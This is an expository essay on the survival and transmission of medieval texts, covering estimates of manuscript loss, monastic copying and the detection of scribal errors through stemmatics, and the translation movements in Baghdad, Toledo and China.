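Copies kept in different buildings can still be lost for the same reason. Only about 500 manuscripts survive from the years 500 to 750 in the lands of the Merovingian kings, compared with 7,000 from the Carolingian empire of the following century and a half. The later period produced more books, but Declercq also points to the new, uniform script that the Carolingians introduced. Older books became hard to read, and most of them disappeared wherever they were kept. To survive the change, a work needed someone to copy it into the new script while people could still read the old one.

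### Books from a more distant past

*Transmission and Survival of Iberian Patristic Texts (3rd–5th Centuries)* (Guidi, Moins and Camps, 2025) examines the Church Fathers of Spain and Portugal, early Christian writers whose works scribes copied for a thousand years. The researchers found 67 texts in 1,159 manuscripts. Two poetic works by Juvencus and Prudentius account for more than 300 of the manuscripts, probably because medieval schools taught them. The statistical analysis focuses on the 61 prose texts.

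Sixteen of the prose texts exist in one manuscript and four in two, so Chao1 gives 16² / (2 × 4) = 32 missing texts and a survival rate of at most about two-thirds. Guidi and her co-authors also ran a birth-and-death model, with a period of new writing, almost a thousand years of copying and a final period of loss. It estimated that there were originally 313 prose texts, of which about 20% survive. For manuscripts, the upper limit on survival was 10% and the model's central estimate was 0.5%. The results are compatible because Chao1 gives only an upper limit on survival, but they leave open whether a third or four-fifths of the texts disappeared.

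Neither answer is obviously better. The model uses one copy rate and one loss rate for the whole Middle Ages, though sixth-century scribes probably didn't work at the same pace as fifteenth-century ones. Its estimates of the original number of manuscripts range from 37,000 to more than two million. Chao1, on the other hand, suggests that these texts survived better than French romances up to a thousand years younger, despite the collapse of the western Roman Empire and several conquests of the peninsula. Perhaps the clergy took better care of them. Many short sermons and letters also survived because medieval compilers put them into larger collections, where they benefited from demand for the whole book.

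A constant loss rate would also mean that nearly all surviving manuscripts are recent, because older ones have had more time to disappear. Under the first estimate of loss rates in *Why Do Older Books Survive (Sometimes)?* (Godreau, Moins and colleagues, 2025), a French manuscript from 1450 would be 15 times more likely to survive than one from 1300. Yet the surviving chivalric manuscripts include a large group from around 1300. For that many to remain, scribes would have had to copy most manuscripts several times a year, which nobody thinks they did.

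Godreau and his co-authors suggest that there were two kinds of book. Diffusion copies were plain and practical, and people wore them out by using them and copying from them. Conservation copies were well made and often richly decorated, and stayed on a collector's shelf, where they were safer but seldom copied. Under this model, the diffusion copies keep a work in circulation, and occasionally a scribe makes a conservation copy that outlasts them. The surviving books then give a better picture of what people were copying at the time, including the growth of the thirteenth century and the crisis of the fourteenth.

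The idea fits what historians know about individual books, but the evidence from the model is still weak. Godreau's team had no data on which surviving copies were conservation copies, so for their first test they assumed that all of them were and that such copies never disappeared. A reasonable fit to the dates under those assumptions does little to test the idea. There are also exceptions, such as the Oxford manuscript of the *Song of Roland*, a plain booklet from around 1130.

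Some stories survived because they existed in more than one language. In their study of translation, Kestemont and colleagues matched French chivalric stories with Dutch ones and found 38 that still exist in both languages. They estimate that the two literatures originally shared at least 57. Most of the others survive only in French, and there is little sign that many shared stories vanished from both languages. More rarely, only the Dutch version remains, as with the French *Roman de Torrez*. Scholars know the French book existed because an old library inventory lists it, and the Dutch translation preserves its plot but not the French author's wording.

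## Monastic copying and the detection of copying errors

Each new copy made a work less likely to disappear, but it also gave a scribe a chance to change the wording. Monks did most of the copying in western Europe between about 550 and 1150, and the better-run monasteries had routines for catching mistakes. Modern editors depend on the mistakes the monks missed to trace how copies are related, because two copies with the same mistake usually share an ancestor.

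### How a monastery made a book

Only some monasteries had a dedicated writing room, which historians call a scriptorium, and many monks wrote in the library or in their own rooms. A scribe needed an existing copy to work from, called an exemplar, and the nearest one often belonged to another monastery. The monks of Murbach, in Alsace, marked missing works in their ninth-century library catalogue with notes such as "we are still looking for" and "we do not yet have". Heinzer (2021), in *Preaching with the Hands*, takes these notes as a sign that the monks expected to borrow from other monasteries.

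Letters from the twelfth century describe such loans. Peter the Venerable, abbot of Cluny, sent books by the Church Fathers to the Grande Chartreuse, the first house of the Carthusian order, at the request of its prior, Guigo. Peter reported that Cluny's copy of one commentary on the Psalms had the same corrupt passage as Guigo's, so it could not be used to correct the error. In return he asked to borrow a volume of Augustine's letters, because a bear had destroyed part of Cluny's copy. He also sent a messenger to an abbey near La Rochelle for a rare work by Prosper of Aquitaine.

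Workers next made the parchment by soaking the skins of calves, sheep or goats in lime, scraping off the hair, stretching the skins on frames to dry and scraping them again until they were smooth enough to write on. A scribe or an assistant then cut the sheets, pricked holes down the margins and ruled lines between them. The Codex Amiatinus, a complete Latin Bible that monks in Northumbria made shortly after 700, probably took about 500 skins. It weighs 34 kg, according to the Hellenic Society (2020).

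Copying was slow. In an early version of their simulation, Camps and colleagues allowed about three months for a 200-page manuscript. Scribes complained in notes at the end of their books that "three fingers write, but the entire body strives". Their superiors offered a religious reward. Cassiodorus, a sixth-century Roman statesman who ended his life among monks, told scribes that they were preaching with their hands and that every word of scripture they copied wounded Satan. Guigo took up the idea in the 1120s and had almost every new Carthusian learn to copy. Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, repeated it in a 1492 treatise in praise of scribes and then had the treatise printed.

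Copying by hand gave scribes many chances to make mistakes. A scribe had to dip the pen every few words, and The Textual Mechanic (2016), a blog on ancient manuscripts, summarises an argument by Peter Head and Mike Warren that each dip could distract the eye, the memory or the hand. Poor parchment also made copying harder, and the scribe of Codex Bezae, an early copy of the Gospels and Acts, had to write around a large hole. One of the most common errors is the eye-skip. When the same words occur twice close together, a scribe who has just written the first occurrence may look back at the manuscript being copied, find the second and continue from there, omitting everything in between.

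Cassiodorus wrote the *Institutiones* as a reading guide for the monks of Vivarium, the monastery on his family estate in southern Italy, and described in it how to check copied books. He warned that books needed correcting before anyone learned from them, because memorized mistakes are hard to unlearn. To check his own Bible, he had friends read older copies aloud while he compared the text. He split the Psalms into three volumes for convenience, but told the monks to keep one complete copy in the library to consult whenever a passage looked wrong.

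Cassiodorus also worried that correctors might guess in haste and leave later readers with the results. A bad guess can do more harm than a slip of the pen, because readers have no reason to check a sentence that makes sense. His remedy was to teach spelling, and he wrote a manual on it at ninety-two.

Calling Cassiodorus the saviour of ancient learning would be an exaggeration. In his biography *Cassiodorus*, O'Donnell notes that the ruined church at what is probably the site of his monastery, Vivarium, measures only 20 metres by 12, which would have suited a community of 25 to 50 monks. Some of the books the monks translated there became popular across Europe, but the monastery did not last. According to the Hellenic Society, its library was for sale by 679, when the Northumbrian abbot Ceolfrith bought a huge Bible of Cassiodorus's that his own monks later drew on for the Codex Amiatinus.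 O'Donnell, more cautiously, writes that nothing is known of how Vivarium ended.

Cassiodorus's contemporary Benedict, the founder of Monte Cassino, had more influence on monasteries in the long run. His rule sets aside hours for reading every day but gives no instructions for copying books. At the start of Lent, each monk receives a book to read from beginning to end. While the monks read, one or two senior monks go round to check that nobody is idling or gossiping. A house that followed the rule needed at least as many books as monks, and someone to keep track of the books. Monasteries stored their books in cupboards, listed them in catalogues and often demanded a pledge, sometimes another book, before lending one out.

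### Charlemagne's schools and a new script

Copying increased sharply under Charlemagne, who ruled the Franks from 768 to 814, and his successors. In a letter on learning, which his adviser Alcuin may have drafted, Charlemagne complained that monks' letters to him expressed pious thoughts in clumsy Latin, and he feared that people who wrote so badly would also misunderstand scripture. In 789 he ordered that only grown men, working with care, should copy gospels, psalters and missals. He also ordered monasteries and cathedrals to run schools, which needed textbooks, including works by pagan authors whose Latin was worth imitating.

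Scribes at abbeys such as Corbie were already developing a new script, Carolingian minuscule, with small, rounded, mostly separate letters and clearer spaces between words. It spread through the empire, so a monk could read a book from a distant monastery without first learning the local handwriting. Modern lower-case type descends from it.

Eltjo Buringh and the economic historian Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated in 2009 that western Europe produced about 44,000 manuscripts in the eighth century, 200,000 in the ninth and 137,000 in the tenth. The totals are rough because they were calculated from surviving books using assumed rates of loss. Errors in those rates would not easily explain the steep ninth-century rise, which also fits what historians know of the new schools.

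The new copies also replaced older ones. A scribe who misread an unfamiliar old letterform put the mistake into a clean, legible book, and the monks then had little reason to keep the older copy. Many ancient Latin works survived this period in one or two copies. *On the Nature of Things*, a poem by Lucretius about atoms and the fear of death, survives complete in two ninth-century manuscripts, and both descend from the same lost one.

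### What the monks passed over or erased

Monks copied what they needed. Guidi and colleagues note that books for worship and the major Church Fathers circulated widely, and that schools kept up demand for classical texts that helped teach reading and rhetoric. Every book on the list Peter sent to Guigo was by a Church Father. A treatise on engineering or a volume of love poems could be lost simply because no monk spent three months copying it.

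Correction could also mean changing what an author had written. Cassiodorus admired the monastic writer John Cassian but thought him wrong about free will. He told his monks to look for a version by Victor, an African bishop, who had corrected Cassian's works and filled in what was missing. If only Victor's version had survived, readers might now believe that Cassian was more orthodox than he was.

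Parchment was valuable enough to reuse, so scribes sometimes scraped or washed off an old text and wrote a new one over it, producing what scholars call a palimpsest. The most famous one began as a tenth-century Greek copy of works by Archimedes. A scribe erased the mathematics, cut the sheets apart, folded them in half and wrote prayers across the old lines, completing the prayer book in 1229. The Danish scholar Johan Ludvig Heiberg read much of the faint text in 1906. The text includes the only known copy of the *Method*, in which Archimedes explains how he found his theorems by imagining shapes on a balance. Between 1999 and 2008, researchers photographed the pages in many wavelengths and used X-rays to detect iron in the ink, which let them read passages that Heiberg had missed.

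The erasure also helped to save the book, because monks had a use for the prayers and kept looking after it. Guidi and her co-authors write that reuse made some manuscripts last longer. At Bobbio, in northern Italy, a scribe wrote Augustine's commentary on the Psalms over Cicero's *Republic*, and most of what survives of the *Republic* comes from that palimpsest.

Monasteries could also fail or lose their protectors. Raiders first destroyed Monte Cassino in 581, about half a century after its founding. In England, Henry VIII closed every monastery between 1536 and 1540. Collectors rescued some of the books, and others became scrap. One surviving book is a copy of the *Mirror of the Blessed Life of Jesus Christ*, by the English Carthusian Nicholas Love. Kovac reports in *Missing pages of priceless missing Henry VIII–era manuscript finally found* (2026) that it once belonged to John Gage, who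 helped the king close the monasteries.

### Finding errors by comparing copies

When the original is gone, an editor has only later copies, known as witnesses, and they disagree. The obvious solution is to print whatever most of them have. An invented sentence from a monastery's chronicle shows how this can go wrong. The original, now lost, read:

*The abbot lent four books to the priory and two books to the bishop in March.*

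A scribe copied it, and his eye skipped from the first "books to the" to the second. He also misread the month and wrote:

*The abbot lent four books to the bishop in May.*

Editors label lost manuscripts with Greek letters, so this one is β. Three scribes copied β, and their copies, A, B and C, survive. The fourth surviving manuscript, D, descends from the original independently of β. Each surviving copy also has a mistake of its own.

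| | A | B | C | D | Majority | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | abbot | abbot | abbot | abbess | abbot | abbot |
| Verb | lent | lent | sent | lent | lent | lent |
| Number | four | forty | four | four | four | four |
| Items | hooks | books | books | books | books | books |
| Recipients | bishop | bishop | bishop | priory and bishop | bishop | priory and bishop |
| Month | May | May | May | March | May | March |

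The majority reading is right four times and wrong twice. Following it removes the mistakes found in only one witness but keeps both of β's mistakes, because β's three copies repeat them.

Nineteenth-century scholars developed the common-errors method to work out how manuscripts are related. Two manuscripts that share a correct reading may each have inherited it from the original, so their agreement is not evidence of a closer relationship. A shared error is such evidence if two scribes would hardly have made it independently, and editors call this kind of error conjunctive. They call an error separative if a later scribe could hardly have noticed and corrected it.

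In the example, the editor first notices that A, B and C lack the priory. The repeated words explain how a scribe could have lost it, whereas nobody had an obvious reason to invent a second loan, so the short version is probably the error. It links A, B and C. It also separates D from them, because a scribe who had only the short version could not have guessed the missing words. The mistakes peculiar to A, B and C suggest that none of the three is the source of the others. The editor can now draw a family tree, or stemma:

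```
       original
       /      \
      β        D
    / | \
   A  B  C
```

A single shared eye-skip is weak evidence that two manuscripts have a common source, since the same repeated words can lead different scribes to make the same mistake independently. A reliable stemma needs several shared errors that support the same relationships.

The editor uses the tree to give each branch one vote. The copies of β are evidence of what β contained, and taking the majority reading among them removes "hooks", "forty" and "sent". The editor then compares β with D, with one vote each. The eye-skip settles the question of the priory in D's favour, but nothing in the text settles whether the month was March or May, or whether an abbot or an abbess lent the books. D is in fact right about the month and wrong about the lender, but the editor needs a witness from a third branch to establish this, or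 outside evidence such as a charter that names the head of the house.

Extra copies of β add little evidence about the original because they repeat β's errors, just as extra judges add little when their errors are correlated. If every scribe gets one word in a hundred wrong, a majority of three separate copies of the original would be wrong in at most about three words in 10,000. A majority of three or even thirty copies of β would be wrong wherever β is wrong, which is about one word in a hundred.

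The method can reveal a lot about a lost book. Karl Lachmann, the German scholar most closely associated with it, published an edition of Lucretius in 1850. Four passages of about 52 lines each were out of place in one of the ninth-century manuscripts. Lachmann inferred that four leaves had come loose in an ancestor of that manuscript, and that its pages had 26 lines each.

### Copies of copies and mixed descent

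If a scribe made a fifth copy, E, directly from B, it would add no evidence about the original. The editor already has B, and any differences in E come from its scribe. According to the *Codex descriptus* entry in the *Parvum Lexicon Stemmatologicum*, an online dictionary of the field, the test for a derivative copy is whether it contains all the errors of its source and at least one more. Editors set such copies aside when they reconstruct a text, though historians still use them to find out who was reading it. A derivative copy becomes useful to editors again if its source has lost pages since the copy was made.

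An editor risks setting aside too much. Suppose E has "four" where B has "forty". E's scribe may have found forty books implausible and guessed, or may have had access to another manuscript. According to the lexicon's entry on *Eliminatio codicum descriptorum*, an editor has to show that all such differences are guesses. Otherwise E may be B's sibling and contain evidence of its own.

A late copy can still be valuable. *A digital perspective on the role of a stemma in material-philological transmission* (2025), a study of an Icelandic saga, follows what it calls a fundamental rule of the field, that more recent manuscripts are not necessarily worse. For example, a scribe in 1650 could have copied a very good manuscript from 1200 that has since burned.

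How often editors can discard copies depends on how many manuscripts have been lost. In the stemmata of medieval French tales that Camps and colleagues collected, only 2% of the links join one surviving manuscript directly to another. Losses are lighter for more recent texts. Two Icelandic poems known together as *Svipdagsmál* survive in 46 manuscripts, all from after about 1650, and outside evidence links fourteen of them as exemplar and copy.

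A family tree also assumes that each manuscript has one parent. Some have more because a scribe used several exemplars at once, a practice that *On the Reconstruction of Text Phylogeny Trees* lists among the main obstacles to recovering a text's history. Editors call this mixed descent or contamination. Suppose the owner of C borrowed D and added the missing priory in C's margin, and the next scribe copied the addition into the text. The new copy would have the priory, like D, but "May", like A and B. If C were lost, an editor might mistake the new copy for a third independent witness and wrongly count a majority for β's "May".

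Careful monks were especially likely to mix readings from different manuscripts, because they corrected one copy against another. Cassiodorus checked his Bible against several older copies, and Peter the Venerable and Guigo of the Grande Chartreuse lent each other books partly so that they could repair their own. This gave their readers a better text but made it harder for editors centuries later to work out which manuscripts were copied from which.

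Of the French stemmata, 28% include at least one case of mixed descent, but Camps and colleagues count only 2% of manuscripts as having more than one parent. These figures may understate the mixing, since editors are less likely to draw a stemma when the manuscripts are badly mixed. Bibles are among the difficult cases. *Quantitative Stemmatology and Open Recensio* (2026) tests computer methods on eight witnesses of a medieval French Bible, a text that scribes revised in layers and compared across copies.

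### Bédier's objection

Ties like the one between β and D are normal. In 1928 the French scholar Joseph Bédier pointed out that, by his count, 95.5% of the stemmata editors had published divided into two branches at the top. An editor with three branches often has to accept the reading that two of them support, but an editor with only two may choose between them when they disagree. Bédier suspected that editors liked this freedom and kept finding reasons to merge branches until two remained.

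Bédier proposed that editors should pick one good manuscript and print it with as few changes as possible. Many French medievalists agreed. According to the lexicon's entry on *Bédier, Joseph*, they did so partly because this was faster and they wanted to publish more medieval French texts than their German rivals. Bédier himself sometimes rewrote his chosen manuscript. His approach gives readers a text that medieval people actually read, whereas a reconstruction may match no book that ever existed, but it also reproduces the chosen manuscript's errors. An editor who chose A as the best witness to the chronicle, for example, would print its mistaken statement that the abbot lent the bishop four hooks.

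In later counts, 70% to 83% of trees had two branches, a smaller share than Bédier found but still a large majority. Lost manuscripts alone could produce many of these trees. Suppose scribes made five copies of an original, and each copy had a 20% chance of leaving any descendants today. At least two of the five lines would survive in about 26% of cases, and in 78% of those cases exactly two would. If only one line survived, the top of the tree would move down to a later manuscript, where the same thing could happen again.

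Camps and his co-authors tested this with the birth-and-death simulation they had used to estimate losses. They simulated family trees of manuscripts, removed the manuscripts that had not survived and had a program draw the correct stemma for the rest. These stemmata involved no editorial judgment about readings, yet 57% to 67% of them had two branches at the top, depending on the assumed history of copying. Among 117 real stemmata the figure was 77%, with an uncertainty range of 65% to 86%.

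They conclude that they have solved Bédier's paradox. They have shown that a majority of two-branched trees is not evidence of bias. But the simulated proportions of such trees are ten to twenty percentage points below the real one, and real trees are also more lopsided, with many witnesses on one side and few on the other. Uneven losses between regions might explain this, as might a weaker version of the habit Bédier suspected. The simulation cannot rule out that habit because it involves no judgement about whether a reading is an error.

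In the simulation, the latest common ancestor of the surviving copies was typically one to two generations of copying away from the original, or slightly more. Unless a later scribe happened to correct it, a mistake from those generations is in every surviving copy, so an editor cannot find it by comparing them. The editor can only notice that a passage makes poor sense and guess at the original wording. The gap between the original and the common ancestor was smallest for works that scribes copied most when the works were new.

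### Counts and proofreading

Comparing copies finds errors only after they are made, and only if more than one line of copies survives. Some communities instead built checks into the text or its production. The Masoretes, Jewish scholars who worked mainly in Tiberias and Babylonia from about the seventh to the tenth century, added notes for scribes around the text of the Hebrew Bible. They recorded the number of verses in each book (1,534 for Genesis) and counted words and letters in parts of the text. In the margins they noted how many times an unusual spelling occurred, which warned scribes not to replace it with the ordinary one.

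In the chronicle example, a reader with only β and a note that the original sentence had 16 words could have detected the eye-skip at once, because β has ten. A word count would not reveal the change from "March" to "May", but a letter count would. Neither would reveal the substitution of "sent" for "lent", but a note about that particular word could help.

Counts can only preserve the text that people had when they counted. Before the discovery of the first Dead Sea Scrolls in 1947, the oldest known Hebrew manuscripts of the whole or nearly the whole Bible dated from the tenth and early eleventh centuries. The scrolls are about a thousand years older. Some match the Masoretic text closely, which is good evidence that the scribes in between copied carefully, but others differ, so several versions were in circulation long before the Masoretes began. Their notes could keep one version stable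 but couldn't show that it was the original. The counts could also be wrong. The Talmud, a collection of Jewish law and commentary, identifies the middle letter of the Torah, the first five books of the Bible, but in today's text that letter is several thousand places from the middle.

In Korea, the government concentrated on checking the text before anyone reproduced it. In 1232, Mongol invaders burned a set of woodblocks used to print the Buddhist scriptures. Between 1236 and 1251, the Koreans carved a replacement, the Tripitaka Koreana, with about 52 million characters on more than 80,000 blocks. A mistake on a block would appear in every copy printed from it, but a reader had to find it only once, and a carver could then cut out the wrong character and insert a new piece of wood.

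A monk named Sugi led the proofreading. He and his assistants compared the first Korean edition with a Chinese edition from the Song dynasty and another from the Khitan empire to the north. Following the majority would have been unreliable, because the first Korean edition was largely a copy of the Song one. Sugi judged the differences case by case, and in a number of places he followed the Khitan edition against the other two. The finished blocks hold 52 million characters and probably contain some errors, though popular accounts say they have none. Sugi left thirty volumes of notes on what he had changed and why, so later scholars could check his decisions against the same sources.

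## Translation movements in Baghdad, Toledo and China

A translation can preserve a work whose original later disappears. But readers who don't know the original language cannot tell a faithful sentence from a mistaken one, and comparing copies of the translation won't reveal the translator's mistakes, because every copy descends from the translator's text. Baghdad, Toledo and medieval China each had large translation efforts, and in each place someone recorded which works had been translated and by whom.

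### Who paid for Greek science in Arabic

Between about 750 and 950, translators in Baghdad produced Arabic versions of most of the Greek philosophy, mathematics, astronomy and medicine they could find. They left out nearly all Greek poetry, drama and history. Many translated by way of Syriac, the language of Christians in Syria and Iraq, who had been translating Greek medicine and logic since the sixth century.

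Caliphs were among the first patrons. D'Ancona's survey *Greek into Arabic* cites a tenth-century historian who credits al-Mansur, the founder of Baghdad, with obtaining Euclid's *Elements* and the *Almagest*, Ptolemy's work on astronomy. His successor al-Mahdi had the patriarch Timothy I translate Aristotle's *Topics*. By the ninth century, the clients also included courtiers, scholars and many doctors.

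The most influential explanation is the historian Dimitri Gutas's argument, in his 1998 book *Greek Thought, Arabic Culture*, that the translations met the needs of a new dynasty. The *Topics* teaches a reader to argue for or against any thesis, which was useful to a Muslim ruler with learned Christian subjects. Timothy, for example, debated religion with al-Mahdi. Astrology let al-Mansur present his rule as ordained by the stars. It also appealed to his Persian supporters, who had a tradition that Greek science was originally Persian.

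Translators had already been at work for half a century when the caliph al-Ma'mun came to power in 813, although a medieval story traces the translations to a dream in which Aristotle appeared to him. Gutas thinks people close to the caliph invented the dream to support his rationalist policies, while another scholar cited in *Greek into Arabic* attributes it to conservatives attacking the influence of rational science. The story is better evidence of later quarrels than of how the translations began.

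Gutas has critics. George Saliba, a historian of Arabic astronomy, argued that after Arabic replaced Greek and Persian in government offices around 700, officials who had lost their advantage turned to the advanced sciences to win it back. Bhayro (2017), in *Galen in Syriac*, objects that Gutas treated Syriac translations mainly as a step towards Arabic ones that rich patrons would pay for. Bhayro thinks Christian doctors wanted the Syriac versions for their own use. The client records support him. Vagelpohl (2018), in *The user-friendly Galen*, finds that many of the people who ordered medical works in Syriac were practising physicians, whereas most of those who ordered them in Arabic were laymen or scholars. This weakens what Gutas wrote about Syriac, but not his main point that influential people wanted these books and paid well for them.

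### What was the House of Wisdom?

Gutas found very little reliable evidence that the translators worked in an academy called the House of Wisdom, or Bayt al-Hikma, as popular accounts often claim. The Institute of Ismaili Studies, for example, describes it as a research and teaching centre with a library and translation facilities. In a passage that History of Information quotes from his book, Gutas instead reconstructs a palace library that dealt mostly with Persian books and where some astronomers later worked. He also pointed out that Hunayn ibn Ishaq, the best-known translator of the period, never mentions the House of Wisdom in his long letter about translations. *The Abbasid House of Wisdom* also describes a palace library, and attributes its grander reputation to mistranslated Arabic sources and modern national ambitions.

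Gutas probably went too far in separating the House of Wisdom from the Greek translations altogether. *Greek into Arabic* cites an entry in the catalogue of Ibn al-Nadim, a tenth-century Baghdad bookseller. According to the entry, Salm, the director of the House of Wisdom, supervised the scholars who revised a translation of the *Almagest*. Salm also led a mission to Byzantine territory to look for scientific books. The evidence fits a court library whose director sometimes organised translations, but most of the translators whose arrangements are known worked for individual clients.

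### How Hunayn translated Galen

Hunayn (808–873) was a Christian physician from southern Iraq who served at the caliph's court. At 48 he wrote a letter to one of his patrons, the courtier Ali ibn Yahya, describing every translation he knew, in Syriac or Arabic, of works by the second-century Greek physician Galen. He updated the letter eight years later. Gutas (2018), in *A New “Edition” of Ḥunayn's Risāla*, calls it one of the most important medieval documents in the history of medicine and scholarship.

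The letter lists 129 works, according to Explore Galen's *The Texts through Time*. Hunayn translated about ninety of them into Syriac and about forty into Arabic, including many that he translated into both. *Hunayn the Translator* notes that he compiled the list after losing his library. A typical entry, quoted in Leonardo's *Review of Hunayn ibn Ishaq on His Galen Translations*, concerns a short book on the stages of disease. Hunayn reports that a man named Job had already translated it, and that he himself owned a Greek copy but at first had no time for it. He says he later translated it into Syriac and a colleague, Isa, translated it into Arabic.

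In his entry on Galen's *On the Sects*, Hunayn writes that he first translated the book as a young man, from a single, very faulty Greek manuscript. When he was in his forties, his nephew and pupil Hubaysh asked him to correct the translation. By then Hunayn had several Greek manuscripts, which he compared to produce one sound Greek text. He then corrected his Syriac translation against that text. He adds that he usually worked this way.

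Finding the manuscripts could be the hardest part of translating them. Hunayn searched Mesopotamia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt for Galen's *On Demonstration*, a long work on scientific proof, and found only about half of it, in Damascus. The Greek text has since disappeared.

Having several manuscripts did not always settle what Galen wrote. In a book on drugs, many of Hunayn's Greek copies had "chasteberry seed" (*lygos*) where he thought Galen had written "flax seed" (*linon*). Galen went on to describe chasteberry leaves as preventing sexual intercourse, which did not fit the passage, so Hunayn concluded that a copyist had confused the two words. As Vagelpohl describes, Hunayn put his reasoning into the translation after the words "Hunayn said", so that readers could distinguish it from Galen's text.

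Hunayn did not mark all his additions. Where Galen wrote "epidemic diseases", Hunayn wrote a definition, describing one disease that strikes many people in the same area, contrary to what they are used to. He often used two Arabic words for one Greek word, and regularly put "Hippocrates said" where the Greek has only "he said". These changes helped doctors who had to treat patients from the book, but they also mean that an editor trying to recover a lost Greek text from the Arabic is working partly from Hunayn's own words.

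Hunayn also told Ali ibn Yahya that a translation depends on the translator's competence and on the person who will read it. He took special care over a book for Salmawayh, an experienced reader. When another doctor, Bukhtishu, found a translation too close to the Greek, Hunayn rewrote it in a simpler, looser style.

Historians have tended to accept Hunayn's low opinion of earlier translators, especially Sergius of Reshaina, a sixth-century priest and doctor. Bhayro points out that Hunayn had a financial reason to disparage his predecessors. He also cites a comparison by Peter Pormann, who found that Hunayn understood the Greek better than Sergius but owed him far more than he admits in his letter. Few people have been able to make wider comparisons, because nearly all of Hunayn's Syriac translations are lost and, when Bhayro wrote, most of the surviving Syriac medical manuscripts were unpublished.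 One of the largest is a palimpsest that apparently contains Sergius's version of Galen's book on drugs.

### Gerard of Cremona and his pupils' list

Three centuries later, some of these Arabic books reached readers of Latin. Gerard of Cremona (1114–87) left Italy because he wanted to study the *Almagest* and could not find it in Latin. He went to Toledo, which a Christian king had taken from its Muslim rulers in 1085. *The Coherence of the Arabic-Latin Translation Program in Toledo* (Burnett, 2001) explains that most people there still spoke Arabic. Gerard learned the language and translated for the rest of his life.

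Gerard of Cremona did not sign any of his translations. After his death, his pupils worried that other people might claim them, so they listed 71 works by subject and attached the list to his translation of the *Tegni*, a short medical handbook in which Galen had listed his own books.

The pupils knew the works well enough to note that Gerard had translated only the first three books of Aristotle's *Meteorology* because someone else had already translated the fourth. But the list is not a complete account of his work. It includes no astrology, although an English visitor, Daniel of Morley, described hearing Gerard defend it. The list also does not distinguish new translations from revisions, and the vocabulary of some works suggests that Gerard improved an existing Latin version. The Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers' *Gerard of Cremona* (2007) gives a total of 76 works.

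Burnett argues that Gerard chose his books according to a plan. Latin schools had long taught the seven liberal arts but lacked good texts for some of them, particularly geometry and astronomy. For natural science, Gerard seems to have used a classification by the tenth-century philosopher al-Farabi, which divides the subject into eight enquiries and names the work by Aristotle that covers each. Gerard translated the books for the first four. Alfred of Shareshill, an Englishman who was probably one of the pupils, then supplied texts on minerals and plants.

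Al-Farabi's scheme called for a book on minerals, but Alfred could find none by Aristotle. He translated some chapters by the Persian philosopher Avicenna and probably added them to the end of the *Meteorology* himself. A note in an Oxford manuscript names the translators of each part but not Avicenna, and many later readers thought Aristotle had written the whole book. The chapters include an attack on alchemy, which European alchemists spent years answering in the belief that it was Aristotle's.

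Nobody knows who paid Gerard, a canon of Toledo cathedral, though a later legend says the king of Castile covered his expenses. Demand for the translations came mostly from schools and new universities elsewhere in Europe, since few people in Toledo could read Latin. Toledo's translators often worked in pairs. For Avicenna's book on the soul, the Jewish philosopher Avendauth translated each Arabic word into the local spoken language, and an archdeacon, Dominicus Gundissalinus, translated that into Latin. Avendauth's own Latin was poor, so he might not have noticed if Gundissalinus had misunderstood him.

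### Chinese translation teams

Monks from Central Asia and India began translating Buddhist scriptures in China in the second century. At first a foreign monk typically recited a text, an interpreter explained it and a Chinese assistant wrote it down. From the early fifth century, rulers paid for much larger projects. When Kumarajiva, a monk from the oasis city of Kucha, retranslated one long scripture in 403, several hundred monks discussed the meaning and the ruler compared the new translation with the older Chinese version. In 645 Xuanzang, who had just returned from India with 657 texts, worked with a smaller team of specialists: twelve monks to check the meaning, nine to compose the Chinese, one expert on Chinese characters and one on Sanskrit.

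A thirteenth-century history by the monk Zhipan describes the procedure at a translation institute that the Song emperor opened in 982. The chief translator read the Sanskrit aloud while colleagues on either side checked its meaning and listened for misreadings. One scribe wrote down the sounds in Chinese characters, and another replaced them with Chinese words. A third man put the words in Chinese order, because a Sanskrit phrase might come out as "bell strike" instead of "strike the bell". Others compared the result with the Sanskrit and cut unnecessary words. Finally, a court official polished the style.

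Polishing could add to the text. Zhipan mentions that the Sanskrit *Heart Sutra* has no equivalent of a Chinese line about passing beyond all suffering, which Buddhists in East Asia still chant. The monk Dao'an (312–385) had already listed five ways Chinese translations departed from their originals, including changing the word order and removing repetitions.

### Catalogues of doubtful scriptures

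Dao'an had a more basic problem. Chinese writers had composed some of the supposed translations themselves, adding features that readers expected of genuine scriptures, such as the opening words "Thus have I heard". Dao'an could not read any Indian language, so in a catalogue compiled in 374 he tried to establish who had translated each work, when and where, and used style to help place those without a translator's name. He listed 26 works as suspicious, comparing them to sand mixed with gold.

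Dao'an's catalogue is lost, but the monk Sengyou copied much of it into his own, around 515. Sengyou also recorded a girl who began reciting scriptures in a trance at about age nine. Her family and admirers wrote down 21 of them. Sengyou listed these works with the suspicious ones because they were not translations, though he did not accuse her of fraud.

Later cataloguers separated doubtful works, whose origin they could not establish, from spurious ones, which they believed to be Chinese inventions. In the most influential catalogue, finished in 730, the monk Zhisheng accepted 1,076 works, listed 14 as doubtful and rejected 392 as spurious.

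These judgments were only as reliable as the earlier records. In 594 the cataloguer Fajing classed the *Awakening of Faith*, a short and very popular treatise, as doubtful because he could not find it in a list of works by the Indian monk Paramartha, its supposed translator. Three years later another cataloguer, Fei Changfang, gave it a translator and a date, as he did for many anonymous works, often on poor evidence. Zhisheng accepted the attribution, and the treatise became a standard text. Most modern scholars think it was written in China, which supports Fajing's doubt.

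An Indian original showed that a scripture came from abroad, but not that it recorded the Buddha's own words, because Indian Buddhists had gone on composing scriptures for centuries after his death. Cataloguers also considered more than a text's origin. Zhisheng listed writings of the Three Stages movement, a Chinese sect that several emperors had suppressed, as spurious, although some of them were openly credited to a Chinese author.

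Official copies and later printed editions of the canon largely followed Zhisheng's list, so many of the works he rejected disappeared from circulation. Scholars know some of them only because copies lay in a sealed cave at Dunhuang, in north-western China, until 1900. Historians of Chinese religion value these forgeries as evidence of what people in China believed.

### Works that survive only in translation

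Some translators preserved works that would otherwise be lost.

| Work | Original language | Surviving translation |
|---|---|---|
| Apollonius, *Conics*, books 5–7 | Greek | Arabic, by Thabit ibn Qurra |
| Diophantus, *Arithmetica*, four books | Greek | Arabic, by Qusta ibn Luqa |
| Galen, commentary on book 2 of Hippocrates' *Epidemics* | Greek | Arabic, by Hunayn |
| Al-Kindi, *On the Five Essences* | Arabic | Latin, by Gerard |
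| Ibn Gabirol, *Fountain of Life* (complete text) | Arabic | Latin, by Gundissalinus and Iohannes Hispanus |
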